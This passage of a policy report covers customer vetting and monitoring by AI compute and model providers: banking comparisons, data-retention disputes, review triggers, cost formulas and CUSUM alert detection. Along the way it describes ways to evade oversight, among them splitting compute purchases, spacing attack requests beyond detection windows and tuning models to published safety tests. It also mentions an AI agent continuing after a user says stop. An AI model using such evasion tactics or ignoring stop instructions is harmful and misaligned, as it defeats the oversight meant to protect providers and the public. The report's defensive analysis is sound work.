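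The scheme also included continuing obligations. The provider would watch for customers that bought far more computing power than their projects seemed to need, or whose use didn't fit their stated purpose. For example, a customer that said it would only run a finished model might appear to be training a new one.

Egan and Heim took two warnings from banking, the first about enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Most checks on AI customers still rest on company policy and, as with bank reporting before 1985, nobody fines a provider for doing them badly.

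The second warning is that customers can evade thresholds. Once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their cash into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. A developer could split its purchases of computing power in a similar way. If checks begin at 100 units, it could buy 90 units from each of three providers and get 270 units without a check. Splitting one large training run across providers is harder than splitting cash because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could divide some projects into separate parts.

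Providers could catch structuring, where a customer splits activity among several providers to avoid detection, by sharing information, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. US law explicitly allows banks to share information about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 financial institutions had registered to do so in fiscal 2025. But only about 1.4 per cent of that year's suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing, so a legal exemption for AI companies might not change much by itself.

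A customer's purpose is harder to verify than its identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer was training a model or running one, and how much computing power it had used. A provider cannot currently confirm what data the customer is training on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The provider might therefore notice an undeclared training run but not know whether the model was meant to forecast weather or design viruses.

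### What became of the US rule

The US government adopted part of the idea in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation removed the order's requirement to report foreign training runs, but identity checks kept part of their legal basis, an earlier order from January 2021.

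Later measures have concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would drop the previous administration's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips. It also published warning signs for exporters and data-centre companies to look out for. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the use of controlled chips through the cloud. These measures cover less than Egan and Heim's scheme, which was also meant to show the government who was building the most powerful models inside the US.

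Sellers of physical chips have less control after approval than cloud companies do. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use, while a provider can cut off cloud access at any time. A US export licence can limit who may use the chips and where, and officials can visit after delivery to check that the chips are still there. These visits can't help with shipments that officials don't know about. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It used false paperwork from the start to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, so this was not a case of a customer changing after approval.

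### What AI companies ask of customers for their strongest models

AI companies have begun to offer some models in two versions. Most customers get one with strict safeguards, and customers whose identity and work the company has checked get a less restricted one. Companies do this because attackers and defenders often need the same answer. A security engineer who asks for a working attack on a hospital's software may be testing a repair, and a criminal could word the request identically.

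OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies this approach to cybersecurity. OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the programme's October 2026 security deadline worked much like a renewal for existing members. OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It offers a less restricted version to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it limited in April 2026 to chosen organisations that used it to find security flaws in important software. A short list of well-known organisations is much easier to check and recheck than thousands of individual applicants. But such a list tends to exclude small firms and independent researchers, much as expensive reviews exclude small charities from banking.

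These programmes ask for more than the one-time form for Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock does, much as banks check high-risk customers more strictly. Account security measures such as hardware keys help to show that the approved person is the one logging in, but they can't show that this person still defends a hospital's network and hasn't moved to a company that sells spyware. To notice that change, a provider would have to reconfirm the person's employer at intervals, preferably with the employer.

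### Where the comparison with banking fails

| | Bank | Compute provider | AI model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The amount, date, sender and recipient of each payment | Hours of chip use and how the chips are connected | Requests and answers, unless the customer runs the model elsewhere |
| What is hard to see | Why the money is moving | What the computation is for | Who will use the answer, and how |
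| Who hears of a suspicion | A national financial intelligence authority | Mostly the company's own staff, with legal duties to report some material, such as child abuse images | The same |
| Where a dropped customer can go | Another bank with similar duties | Another provider, or its own chips | Another provider, or an open model |

Payments have a standard form, so a laundering pattern that one bank discovers can help another. Prompts are less uniform, and a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning an attack. If most bank alerts are false despite the standard data, an AI provider that monitors prompts should expect many false alarms too. However, customers sometimes reveal their intentions in a prompt in a way that a payment would not, for example by asking a model how to hide the payment from the tax authorities.

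Banks also have information sharing and legal protection that AI companies lack. FinCEN can ask thousands of banks at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In fiscal 2025 it did so for 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 positive responses. An AI provider has no comparable way to learn that police are investigating a customer whose requests look ordinary. US law also protects a bank from lawsuits for reporting a customer and forbids the bank from warning the customer. Without similar protection, an AI provider that reports a suspicion may face a claim that it broke its privacy promises.

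Federal examiners inspect a bank's programme every 12 to 18 months, so someone other than the bank judges whether its checks are good enough. This outside inspection is probably the most valuable part of the banking system to copy, because an AI provider has a reason not to look too closely at a customer who pays it. Examiners could inspect a sample of the provider's customer files without reading everyone's prompts.

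Banks and AI providers differ most in what happens after they drop a customer. A company that loses its bank account will face similar questions at the next bank, at least in countries that apply FATF's standards. If it loses access to an AI model, it can try a less careful provider or download an open model that nobody can switch off. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight in one country can also drive AI work to places with weaker rules.

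Customer checks protect the public most when the model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. They protect less as those models improve. A provider with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on checking customers of its newest models, and could relax the checks on an older model once people can download an equally capable one.

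## How do AI providers watch customers after approval, and what does it cost?

AI providers watch approved customers mainly with software that screens each request for signs of misuse. For their strongest models, they have also begun to compare a customer's requests over days or weeks, because harmful work can consist of many steps that each look harmless. This requires storing the requests. Anthropic began storing them in June 2026, many business customers objected, and it announced a different system less than three months later.

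### From filter to ban

Suppose an employee of the translation firm accidentally publishes the firm's API key, the secret code its software sends with each request to identify its account. A thief finds the key and uses it to prepare a break-in at another company.

A classifier first screens the thief's requests, the model's answers or both, and can block the exchange. It works even under zero data retention, but it screens each request separately. It also can't block every question about software flaws, because defenders ask them too.

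The next layer of monitoring compares requests with one another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

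Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks only the successful version can't detect the hundreds of failures before it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

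Comparing requests can also reveal when an AI agent goes wrong without a human attacker. For example, if an agent continues after a user tells it to stop, its later steps may look normal to a monitor whose input doesn't include that instruction.

Account signals are a third source of evidence. The translation firm might normally send 2,000 requests on a working day, all from Lisbon. If 30,000 requests arrive overnight from another continent using the firm's key, someone may have stolen it. These signals don't depend on the content of requests, so a provider can use them even if it has promised not to keep that content. Microsoft's reviewers relied on similar records when they investigated Unit 8200 without opening its files. However, a thief can avoid notice by keeping the volume low, and an honest firm's volume can also jump when it wins a large contract.

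A check at sign-up doesn't protect against credentials stolen later. If a provider verifies a real translation firm and someone then steals the firm's key, the check is still correct because the firm hasn't changed. Each request carries the firm's key but doesn't show who is using it, so the provider can discover the theft only from what the account does afterwards.

When software flags exchanges, a human reviewer may read them and judge whether they are an attack, a security test or a novelist's research. The provider can then warn the customer, restrict the account or ban it. In this case, it should cancel the stolen key and give the firm a new one, since a ban would punish the victim.

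A provider can also respond by watching a customer more closely. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a specific customer's zero data retention on particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it promises the customer written notice first, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop or move elsewhere. US banks, by contrast, must not warn a customer they have reported.

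### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had been considering longer data retention for some time. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by 2 April 2026 the company had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. From that day, prompts and answers from both models had to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic said the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention. They could keep that arrangement for older models and turn on retention in a separate workspace to use the new ones.

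Within a day, on 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the data retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that, if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, an investigation might expose Microsoft's customer data or corporate details to a rival.

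Microsoft was selling the same model to others at the time. Its subsidiary GitHub had added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 9 June, with a notice that the model required data retention, unlike Copilot's other Claude models (GitHub, 2026).

Banks, health providers and law firms could not adopt the new models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Nobody has published the value of the sales Anthropic lost. It would be hard to calculate, because Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a time from 12 June under a US government order.

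In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that data retention could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention, with a new monitoring system called Private Safety Processing.

A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the required logs themselves (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic says it developed this alternative with more than 100 customers. That work must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement, although the timing suggests competitive pressure.

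### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic announced the alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), at the start of September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

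The design responds to an objection from regulated companies, many of which accepted the need for review but objected to who would do it. Rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and the companies already had trained and cleared staff. The customers Anthropic consulted included every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers, so the design may suit smaller firms less well.

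EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and later added Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page limits the offer to customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer in response to misuse.

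Weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic let some customers use its strongest generally available models without it. This concession is the best available evidence of how much the rule was hurting the company. Stolen credentials are a danger for well-known companies working on their own business, exactly the customers Anthropic may have thought posed little risk.

The public beta of EFS followed in late November. When the system detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can retrieve the case from storage or send it to the software they use for other security alerts. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations.

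Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read, write and move the data. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company also runs the safeguards, and the data stays within its environment.

### How the providers' terms compare

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for "Modified Abuse Monitoring", which leaves their content out of these logs, or for zero data retention, which also stops several features from storing it. Customers approved for either option become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

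OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across interactions and send OpenAI only an alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these details to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share content with OpenAI to appeal.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers are | Who can read flagged content |
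|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on their own platforms | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
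| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI's staff |

Zero data retention has exceptions. The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps suspect images for manual review under every data retention arrangement. Anthropic reserves the right to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, even when the customer has zero data retention, according to *API and data retention*.

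Google and Microsoft also host Claude on different terms, so two companies using the same model may have different parties holding and screening their prompts. Google offers one version that it manages, where it handles the data, and another managed by Anthropic under Anthropic's usual retention policy. In Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic handles the data. A Foundry customer with zero data retention had to create a separate Azure subscription to use Fable 5, and EFS was not yet available in Foundry by late November.

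### What the monitoring costs

Storing text costs very little. Suppose a company exchanges a billion tokens a day with a model. At about four characters per token, that is 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. If storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping those logs costs less than $4 a month. Even if the logs are a hundred times larger because agents resend long histories with every request, storage costs about $360 a month.

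Staff cost far more. Help Net Security notes that under EFS, the customer has to staff the queue of alerts. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40 hours each). A large bank already has such a team, but the translation firm has nobody, so an alert about its stolen key could sit unread over a weekend. The workload depends largely on the share of alerts that are false.

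Retention also creates legal work, because a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend its contracts. EFS avoids much of this, but some features don't work with it. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs (large sets of requests to answer later) from EFS customers and does not run its managed agent service for them. On the strongest models, a customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format.

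Both companies' announcements omit the figures needed to work out what monitoring costs the provider: the extra computation for classifiers, the share of legitimate requests wrongly refused, the number of accounts banned and the number of reviewers. The computation could easily matter more than storage. If classifiers added 5 per cent to the cost of each answer, a provider that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay another $50 million. Even a classifier that blocked only one legitimate request in 1,000 would interrupt a customer with 50,000 requests a day about 50 times a day.

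The benefit is just as hard to measure. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but its announcement does not give the number of attacks that were detected only because data was retained. Help Net Security notes that the company argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why this should be 30 days. Anthropic also does not disclose the length of the window that EFS analyses.

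A longer detection window mainly slows attackers down. If a detector raises an alarm after five related requests within a 7-day window, an attacker can avoid the alarm by sending one request every two days, and finish a 20-step attack in 38 days. With a 30-day window, the attacker would have to wait eight days between requests, and the same attack would take 152 days, by which time the target may have repaired its software.

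### Where monitoring does not reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights for download gives up all these layers, because people who run the model on their own computers don't send requests to the developer. The developer also loses them when a company licenses a model and runs it entirely on its own servers, unless the contract requires the company to report.

Many companies host only their own application and still call the provider's model over the internet. The provider can then see the requests and answers but not how the answers are used. If the translation firm's software requests a summary of an asylum interview, the provider can see the summary but not whether an official also read the transcript or rejected the claim based on the summary alone.

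Most comparison of content across requests excludes customers with zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, unless they also use one of the new systems. This weakens oversight most for slow, careful misuse. Some of these customers, such as banks and hospitals, have accounts that would be especially useful to a thief.

A reseller, such as a coding tool, may send thousands of people's requests through one account. If the provider can't tell these users apart, it may mistake innocent questions from several people for one person's attack, or miss an attacker whose requests are mixed in with everyone else's. Anthropic lets customers that build on its models create profiles of their own end customers, which contain no prompts or answers. A reseller that wants to hide its users could supply false profiles. Banning the reseller's account would stop the attacker but also cut off every honest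 user of the tool.

An attacker can also divide the work between providers, asking one company's model about a weakness and another's about remote access. Each provider sees only half the pattern, no matter how long it keeps its logs.

### The case against keeping prompts

People tell AI systems things they would otherwise tell only a colleague, a lawyer or a doctor. A company's prompts may contain unreleased financial results, source code, a client's legal defence or a patient's history. Storing these prompts creates the risk that a hacker will steal them, a court will demand them or a dishonest employee will read them.

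The provider may also be the customer's competitor, which was Microsoft's concern. Many people whose information appears in prompts never agreed to this monitoring. An asylum seeker whose interview goes through a translation tool has no contract with the company that made the model, and probably doesn't know its name.

Providers that retain conversations also treat every customer as a possible suspect to find a few offenders. The work most likely to raise a flag is often legitimate and sensitive, such as security testing or infectious disease research, so reviewers will tend to read the conversations these customers most need to protect. Once a provider has a searchable store of prompts, governments and litigants may want it for purposes unrelated to safety.

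The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data and lets companies store it if they have a lawful basis and keep it no longer than necessary. CX Today's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too sweeping. But a hospital would still have to justify the extra copy, and "the supplier requires it" is a weak justification if another supplier does not.

### What the replies leave unsolved

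Anthropic first responded by restricting and recording access to flagged conversations. Under the June rule, only a small set of approved reviewers could read them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. This discourages casual snooping and lets an auditor reconstruct what happened. But the log can only show that someone has already read a conversation. It doesn't protect against a court order, and customers can see access records only if they are eligible and opt in.

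The promise has also changed. In June, Anthropic's policy allowed staff to read conversations if they were flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing, using tools that prevented copying. A later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives flagging for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen, and does not mention the block on copying. The June policy let Anthropic keep data for more than 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, while the later version extends this to any data that the automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but a customer whose lawyers approved the June wording now has a weaker written promise.

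Another reply is to let software analyse the conversations and show people only totals or categories. A provider could learn, for example, that questions about a certain kind of malware had doubled in a month, without anyone reading a prompt. Totals help providers spot trends but are poor for catching a single attacker among a million users. An alert about one account is more useful for that, but if it contains only a category and a severity, the provider can't check whether the software was right. The software still has to process the full text, so customers must trust that it reveals no more than the provider says.

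Keeping the logs in the customer's cloud answers more of the objection, since the provider's staff can't read the data and the customer decides who can. But it doesn't restore zero data retention because, as Popular AI argues, a mandatory copy still exists wherever it is stored. A hacker who breaks into the customer's cloud account may now find a month of prompts.

Customer-held logs work well against a thief, a rogue employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop them, but they work badly when the customer itself is misusing the model. If Unit 8200 had received the alerts about its own surveillance, it would have had no reason to act on them. OpenAI's version handles this better, because OpenAI also receives the alert's category and severity and can suspend the account. If the customer then refuses to share the content, OpenAI has to decide whether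 to suspend the account with very little evidence of whether the customer is innocent or dangerous.

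## Which events should reopen an approval, and how often should the rest be reviewed?

An approval should reopen when something it relied on changes, such as the model, its tools, the customer's owner or the use. Scheduled reviews are meant to catch changes that these triggers miss. How often to hold them depends on what a review costs, how often customers drift from what was approved, and how much harm they do before anyone notices. Nobody has good figures for the last two, and under illustrative assumptions the interval with the lowest total cost can be anywhere from five months to four years.

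### Two designs for triggers

EU law and the companies' safety policies mostly describe the changes that matter with words such as "material" and "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall, who measured how little outsiders can learn about model updates, propose three more specific triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model fully again |
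| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change beyond a threshold, for example because the model follows a required format less often | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes something around the model, such as its hidden instructions, a safety filter, its tools or the computation allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

"Drift" has a narrow meaning here, a measured change in how the model behaves, and leaves out changes in the customer or the use.

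The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has edited a safety filter and doesn't have to measure anything. But a large provider may make such edits every day, and a customer who receives a list of 300 edits can't tell which ones matter. The capability trigger is more selective, but someone has to rerun the tests after a change to find out whether it applies. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to set them.

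Under R-BED, a method Srivastava published in November 2026, the organisation keeps a record for each test result that supports an approval. The record lists the exact configuration tested, a review date, and the parts of the system the result depends on. When one of those parts changes, a default table determines what happens to the result.

| How much the result depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
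|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. A result marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. If a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and whoever gave the approval may have to reconsider.

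Srivastava applies the table to an invented customer-service agent that pays refunds. Testers have shown that a separate check on the server blocks refunds above a limit. A major change to the model invalidates that result and calls for a new test of whether the agent keeps customers' account data separate, as well as a quick review of a monitoring drill. A fourth result, on how fast staff detect a problem, remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. A small edit to the agent's instructions doesn't reopen any of the four results.

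This saves a lot of retesting if the list of dependencies is complete. If a record lists no dependencies, R-BED requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. A list with one missing entry is more dangerous, because the old result stays in force and nobody has a reason to recheck it. Someone also has to decide whether a change is minor or major, and the team that made the change has an incentive to call it minor.

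Nobody has tested either design in practice. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for independent testing, including whether teams can keep these records at an acceptable cost.

Both designs also focus on the system more than on the customer. They cover a change of tools, such as the translation firm connecting its model to email, but neither has a trigger for another company buying the firm. R-BED records the conditions of a test, so if the firm began screening asylum interviews, that work would fall outside the record, but someone would first have to notice it. A provider therefore needs a separate list of customer events, such as a new owner, a new line of business or a sudden jump in volume.

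### Tuning to the test

A provider that knows exactly what sets off a trigger can avoid it. Suppose the capability trigger applies when the refusal rate on 500 published safety questions falls by more than 2 percentage points. The provider could add those questions to its training data and keep that rate steady even as the model refuses less often on other questions. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who see one safety score every morning will naturally fix whatever lowers it.

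Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished ones, and accept that this would only reduce the problem. New questions make scores harder to compare, since a lower score may mean only that the questions are harder. The tester can avoid this by running the approved version and the current one on the same new questions, if the approved version is still available. Keeping questions unpublished doesn't hide them from a provider that keeps its logs, since the provider has them once a tester sends them.

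A provider could split a large change into several small ones that each stay below the threshold, which is another reason to compare each new version with the approved one.

### How long drift goes unnoticed

Suppose a provider reviews every customer once every *T* years, and each review has a probability *q* of catching a customer who has drifted. Drift can begin at any time between two reviews, so the next review is *T*/2 away on average. If every review is an independent chance, it takes 1/*q* reviews on average to catch the drift. The first of these comes after *T*/2, and each of the others adds another *T*. The mean time unnoticed is therefore:

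*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

If a yearly review catches half of all drift (*T* = 1 and *q* = 0.5), drift goes unnoticed for 1.5 years on average, compared with six months for a yearly review that never misses. The values of *T* and *q* are illustrative, like the others in the calculations that follow.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of changes set off a trigger within 0.05 years, or about 18 days, and the rest wait for a review. The mean falls to:

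0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.63 years

Reviewing everyone twice a year without any triggers would reduce the mean only to 0.75 years and would double the cost of reviews. A yearly review thorough enough to catch 90 per cent of drift would reduce it to 0.61 years. A provider with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve its triggers or make its reviews more thorough than to hold the same weak review more often.

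Customers vary widely around the average of 0.63 years. Changes by the 40 per cent who set off no trigger still go unnoticed for a year and a half, and any customer hiding a change is likely to be in that group.

The formula also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching drift. If the reviewer repeats the same questionnaire, the first review may catch half of the customers that have drifted, but later reviews will catch none of the others. Reviewers should therefore vary what they examine, for example by checking the company register one year and a sample of the customer's work the next.

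### The cheapest interval

More frequent reviews cost more but leave less time for harm. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *r* the share of customers who drift each year, and *H* the harm a drifted customer does per year until someone notices. The yearly cost per customer is:

*c*/*T* + *r* × *H* × *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

The first part is the cost of reviews and the second is the expected harm. As *T* grows, the first part falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total, which is the point where the two parts are equal:

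*T* = √(*c* / (*r* × *H* × (1/*q* − 1/2)))

The formula works only for rare drift, because it treats nearly all customers as still being in their approved state.

Suppose each review costs $500 and catches half of the customers that have drifted. Suppose also that 1 per cent of customers drift each year, and that each one does $200,000 of harm per year until it is caught. The cheapest review interval is √(500/3,000) = 0.41 years, or about five months. Reviews and expected harm then total about $2,450 per customer per year, compared with $3,500 under a yearly review. If only 0.01 per cent of customers drift each year, the cheapest interval is about four years.

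Riskier customers should be reviewed more often, which is the argument for risk tiers. Review frequency should rise with the square root of expected harm, so a customer with 100 times the expected harm needs reviews only ten times as often. If all reviews cost the same and work equally well, banks' customary intervals of one year for high-risk customers and five years for low-risk ones make sense when a high-risk customer's expected harm is 25 times that of a low-risk one. A bank that thinks the ratio is closer to 1,000 should widen the gap between its tiers.

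Good triggers allow longer intervals between reviews. If triggers quickly catch 60 per cent of changes, reviews need to catch only the other 40 per cent, and the interval lengthens from five months to nearly eight.

Srivastava assigns each system to one of four tiers based on how severe the consequences could be, how many people are exposed, how well the safeguards have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current and how quickly staff would detect a problem. He does not put a monetary value on harm. Systems in the highest tier get a daily check of automated signals, a weekly human review, a monthly test of safeguards and an approval that lasts at most 90 days. Those in the lowest get monthly signal checks, yearly reviews and tests, and an approval of up to 365 days. A system that could cause severe or irreversible harm never falls below the second tier, however good its safeguards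 are. These intervals are illustrative defaults too, and nobody has shown that the tiers prevent more harm than treating every system alike.

### What nobody knows about harm

Moderate errors in the formula's inputs raise the total cost only modestly. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the provider's interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is 25 per cent above the minimum. If the true harm is a hundred times the estimate, which is quite possible for AI customers, the interval is ten times too long and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

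Incident reports, like the three known customer cases, are a poor basis for an estimate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. US companies must report certain crashes, but we can learn little about risk from the number of crashes without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

Auditing a random sample gives a fairer estimate of how many customers drift, but measuring rare drift takes a very large sample. Suppose a provider audits 1,000 randomly chosen customers a year after approval and finds that none has drifted. Even if the audits miss nothing, the 95 per cent upper limit for the yearly rate is about 0.3 per cent. The provider therefore can't rule out either a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would call for a review every nine months with the same costs as before, or a rate of 0.01 per cent, which would call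 for one every four years.

The cheapest review interval also depends on whose losses count. If customers' drift does $200,000 of harm a year but only $2,000 of it falls on the provider, the cheapest interval is five months when all the harm is counted and four years when only the provider's share is. Reviewing every four years would make business sense for the provider, but other people would bear most of the harm. This is a good reason for a regulator to set a minimum review frequency for the riskiest customers.

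Finally, the formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. A thief who uses a stolen key to attack a hospital over one weekend will have finished before the next review, whether reviews are yearly or monthly. Only screening requests or a very fast trigger can help with that kind of harm.

### When most alerts are false

Monitoring is faster than scheduled review, but it can bury the provider in false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 have drifted. Its monitoring flags 90 per cent of the drifted customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

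- true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Only about one alert in twelve is correct, even though the monitoring sounds accurate, because honest customers outnumber drifted ones 999 to 1. Banks report a similar share of false alerts.

A better detection rate wouldn't help much. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds nine true alerts, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent removes about 900 false ones. Repeating the test flags more honest customers. If the provider runs it every month with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, about 11 per cent of honest customers will be flagged at least once during the year.

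A provider that automatically suspended every flagged account would cut off 999 honest customers along with 90 that had drifted. Providers should therefore usually investigate an alert before penalizing the customer, except where waiting could be very dangerous. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the list to 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones, but it would miss nine of the drifted customers. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because running similar software over the same prompts would tend to repeat the same mistakes. For example, after an alert about unusual traffic, the provider could look up the company's owners and line of business.

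Alerts can be worth reviewing even when 92 per cent of them are false. If the provider spends $500 reviewing each of the 1,089 alerts and catches half of the drifted customers among them, it finds 45, at about $12,000 each. Reviewing all 100,000 customers in the same way would find 50, at $1 million each.

### How CUSUM adds up weak evidence

A fixed daily limit on flagged requests tends to miss small changes, especially in small accounts. Suppose a customer sends 100 requests a day and a classifier normally flags 1 per cent of them. If the share rises to 2 per cent, the average goes from one flagged request a day to two. The customer already had two or more on about one day in four, so a day with two does not look unusual.

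The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. For every request, it compares how likely the result would be after the change with how likely it was before, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total:

- a flagged request adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693
- an unflagged request adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102

If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. A customer therefore can't build up credit through years of good conduct and use it to hide misuse later. In symbols, after request *n* the total is:

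*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₙ)/*p*₀(*x*ₙ)))

Here *x*ₙ is the result for that request, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probabilities before and after the change. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

The value of *h* determines how often false alarms occur. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that setting *h* = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. If the provider wants an average of at least 100,000 requests between false alarms, it can set *h* to ln(100,000), or about 11.5.

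*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) approximates the detection delay as ln γ divided by the average evidence per observation after the change. Here that average is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039. Detection takes about 11.5/0.0039, or roughly 2,900 requests, which is 29 days for this customer.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest worst-case detection delay possible with the same data when false alarms have to be very rare.

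For a provider with 100,000 customers of this size, the guarantee allows up to 100 false alarms a day, but it is conservative and the real number should be much lower. Raising γ fiftyfold, to 5 million requests, reduces the limit to two a day. This is worth the slower detection, which takes about 3,900 requests instead of 2,900, or ten more days, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ.

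Dolin and colleagues cite earlier research that used CUSUM to track changes in the data going into medical AI. For general AI customers, its main weakness is the assumption that requests are independent. If one employee runs a training exercise and sends 17 flagged requests in a row, the total passes 11.5 and sets off the alarm. The provider could reduce this problem by counting each conversation once, though an attacker might then put all their requests into one long conversation.

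### Slow change

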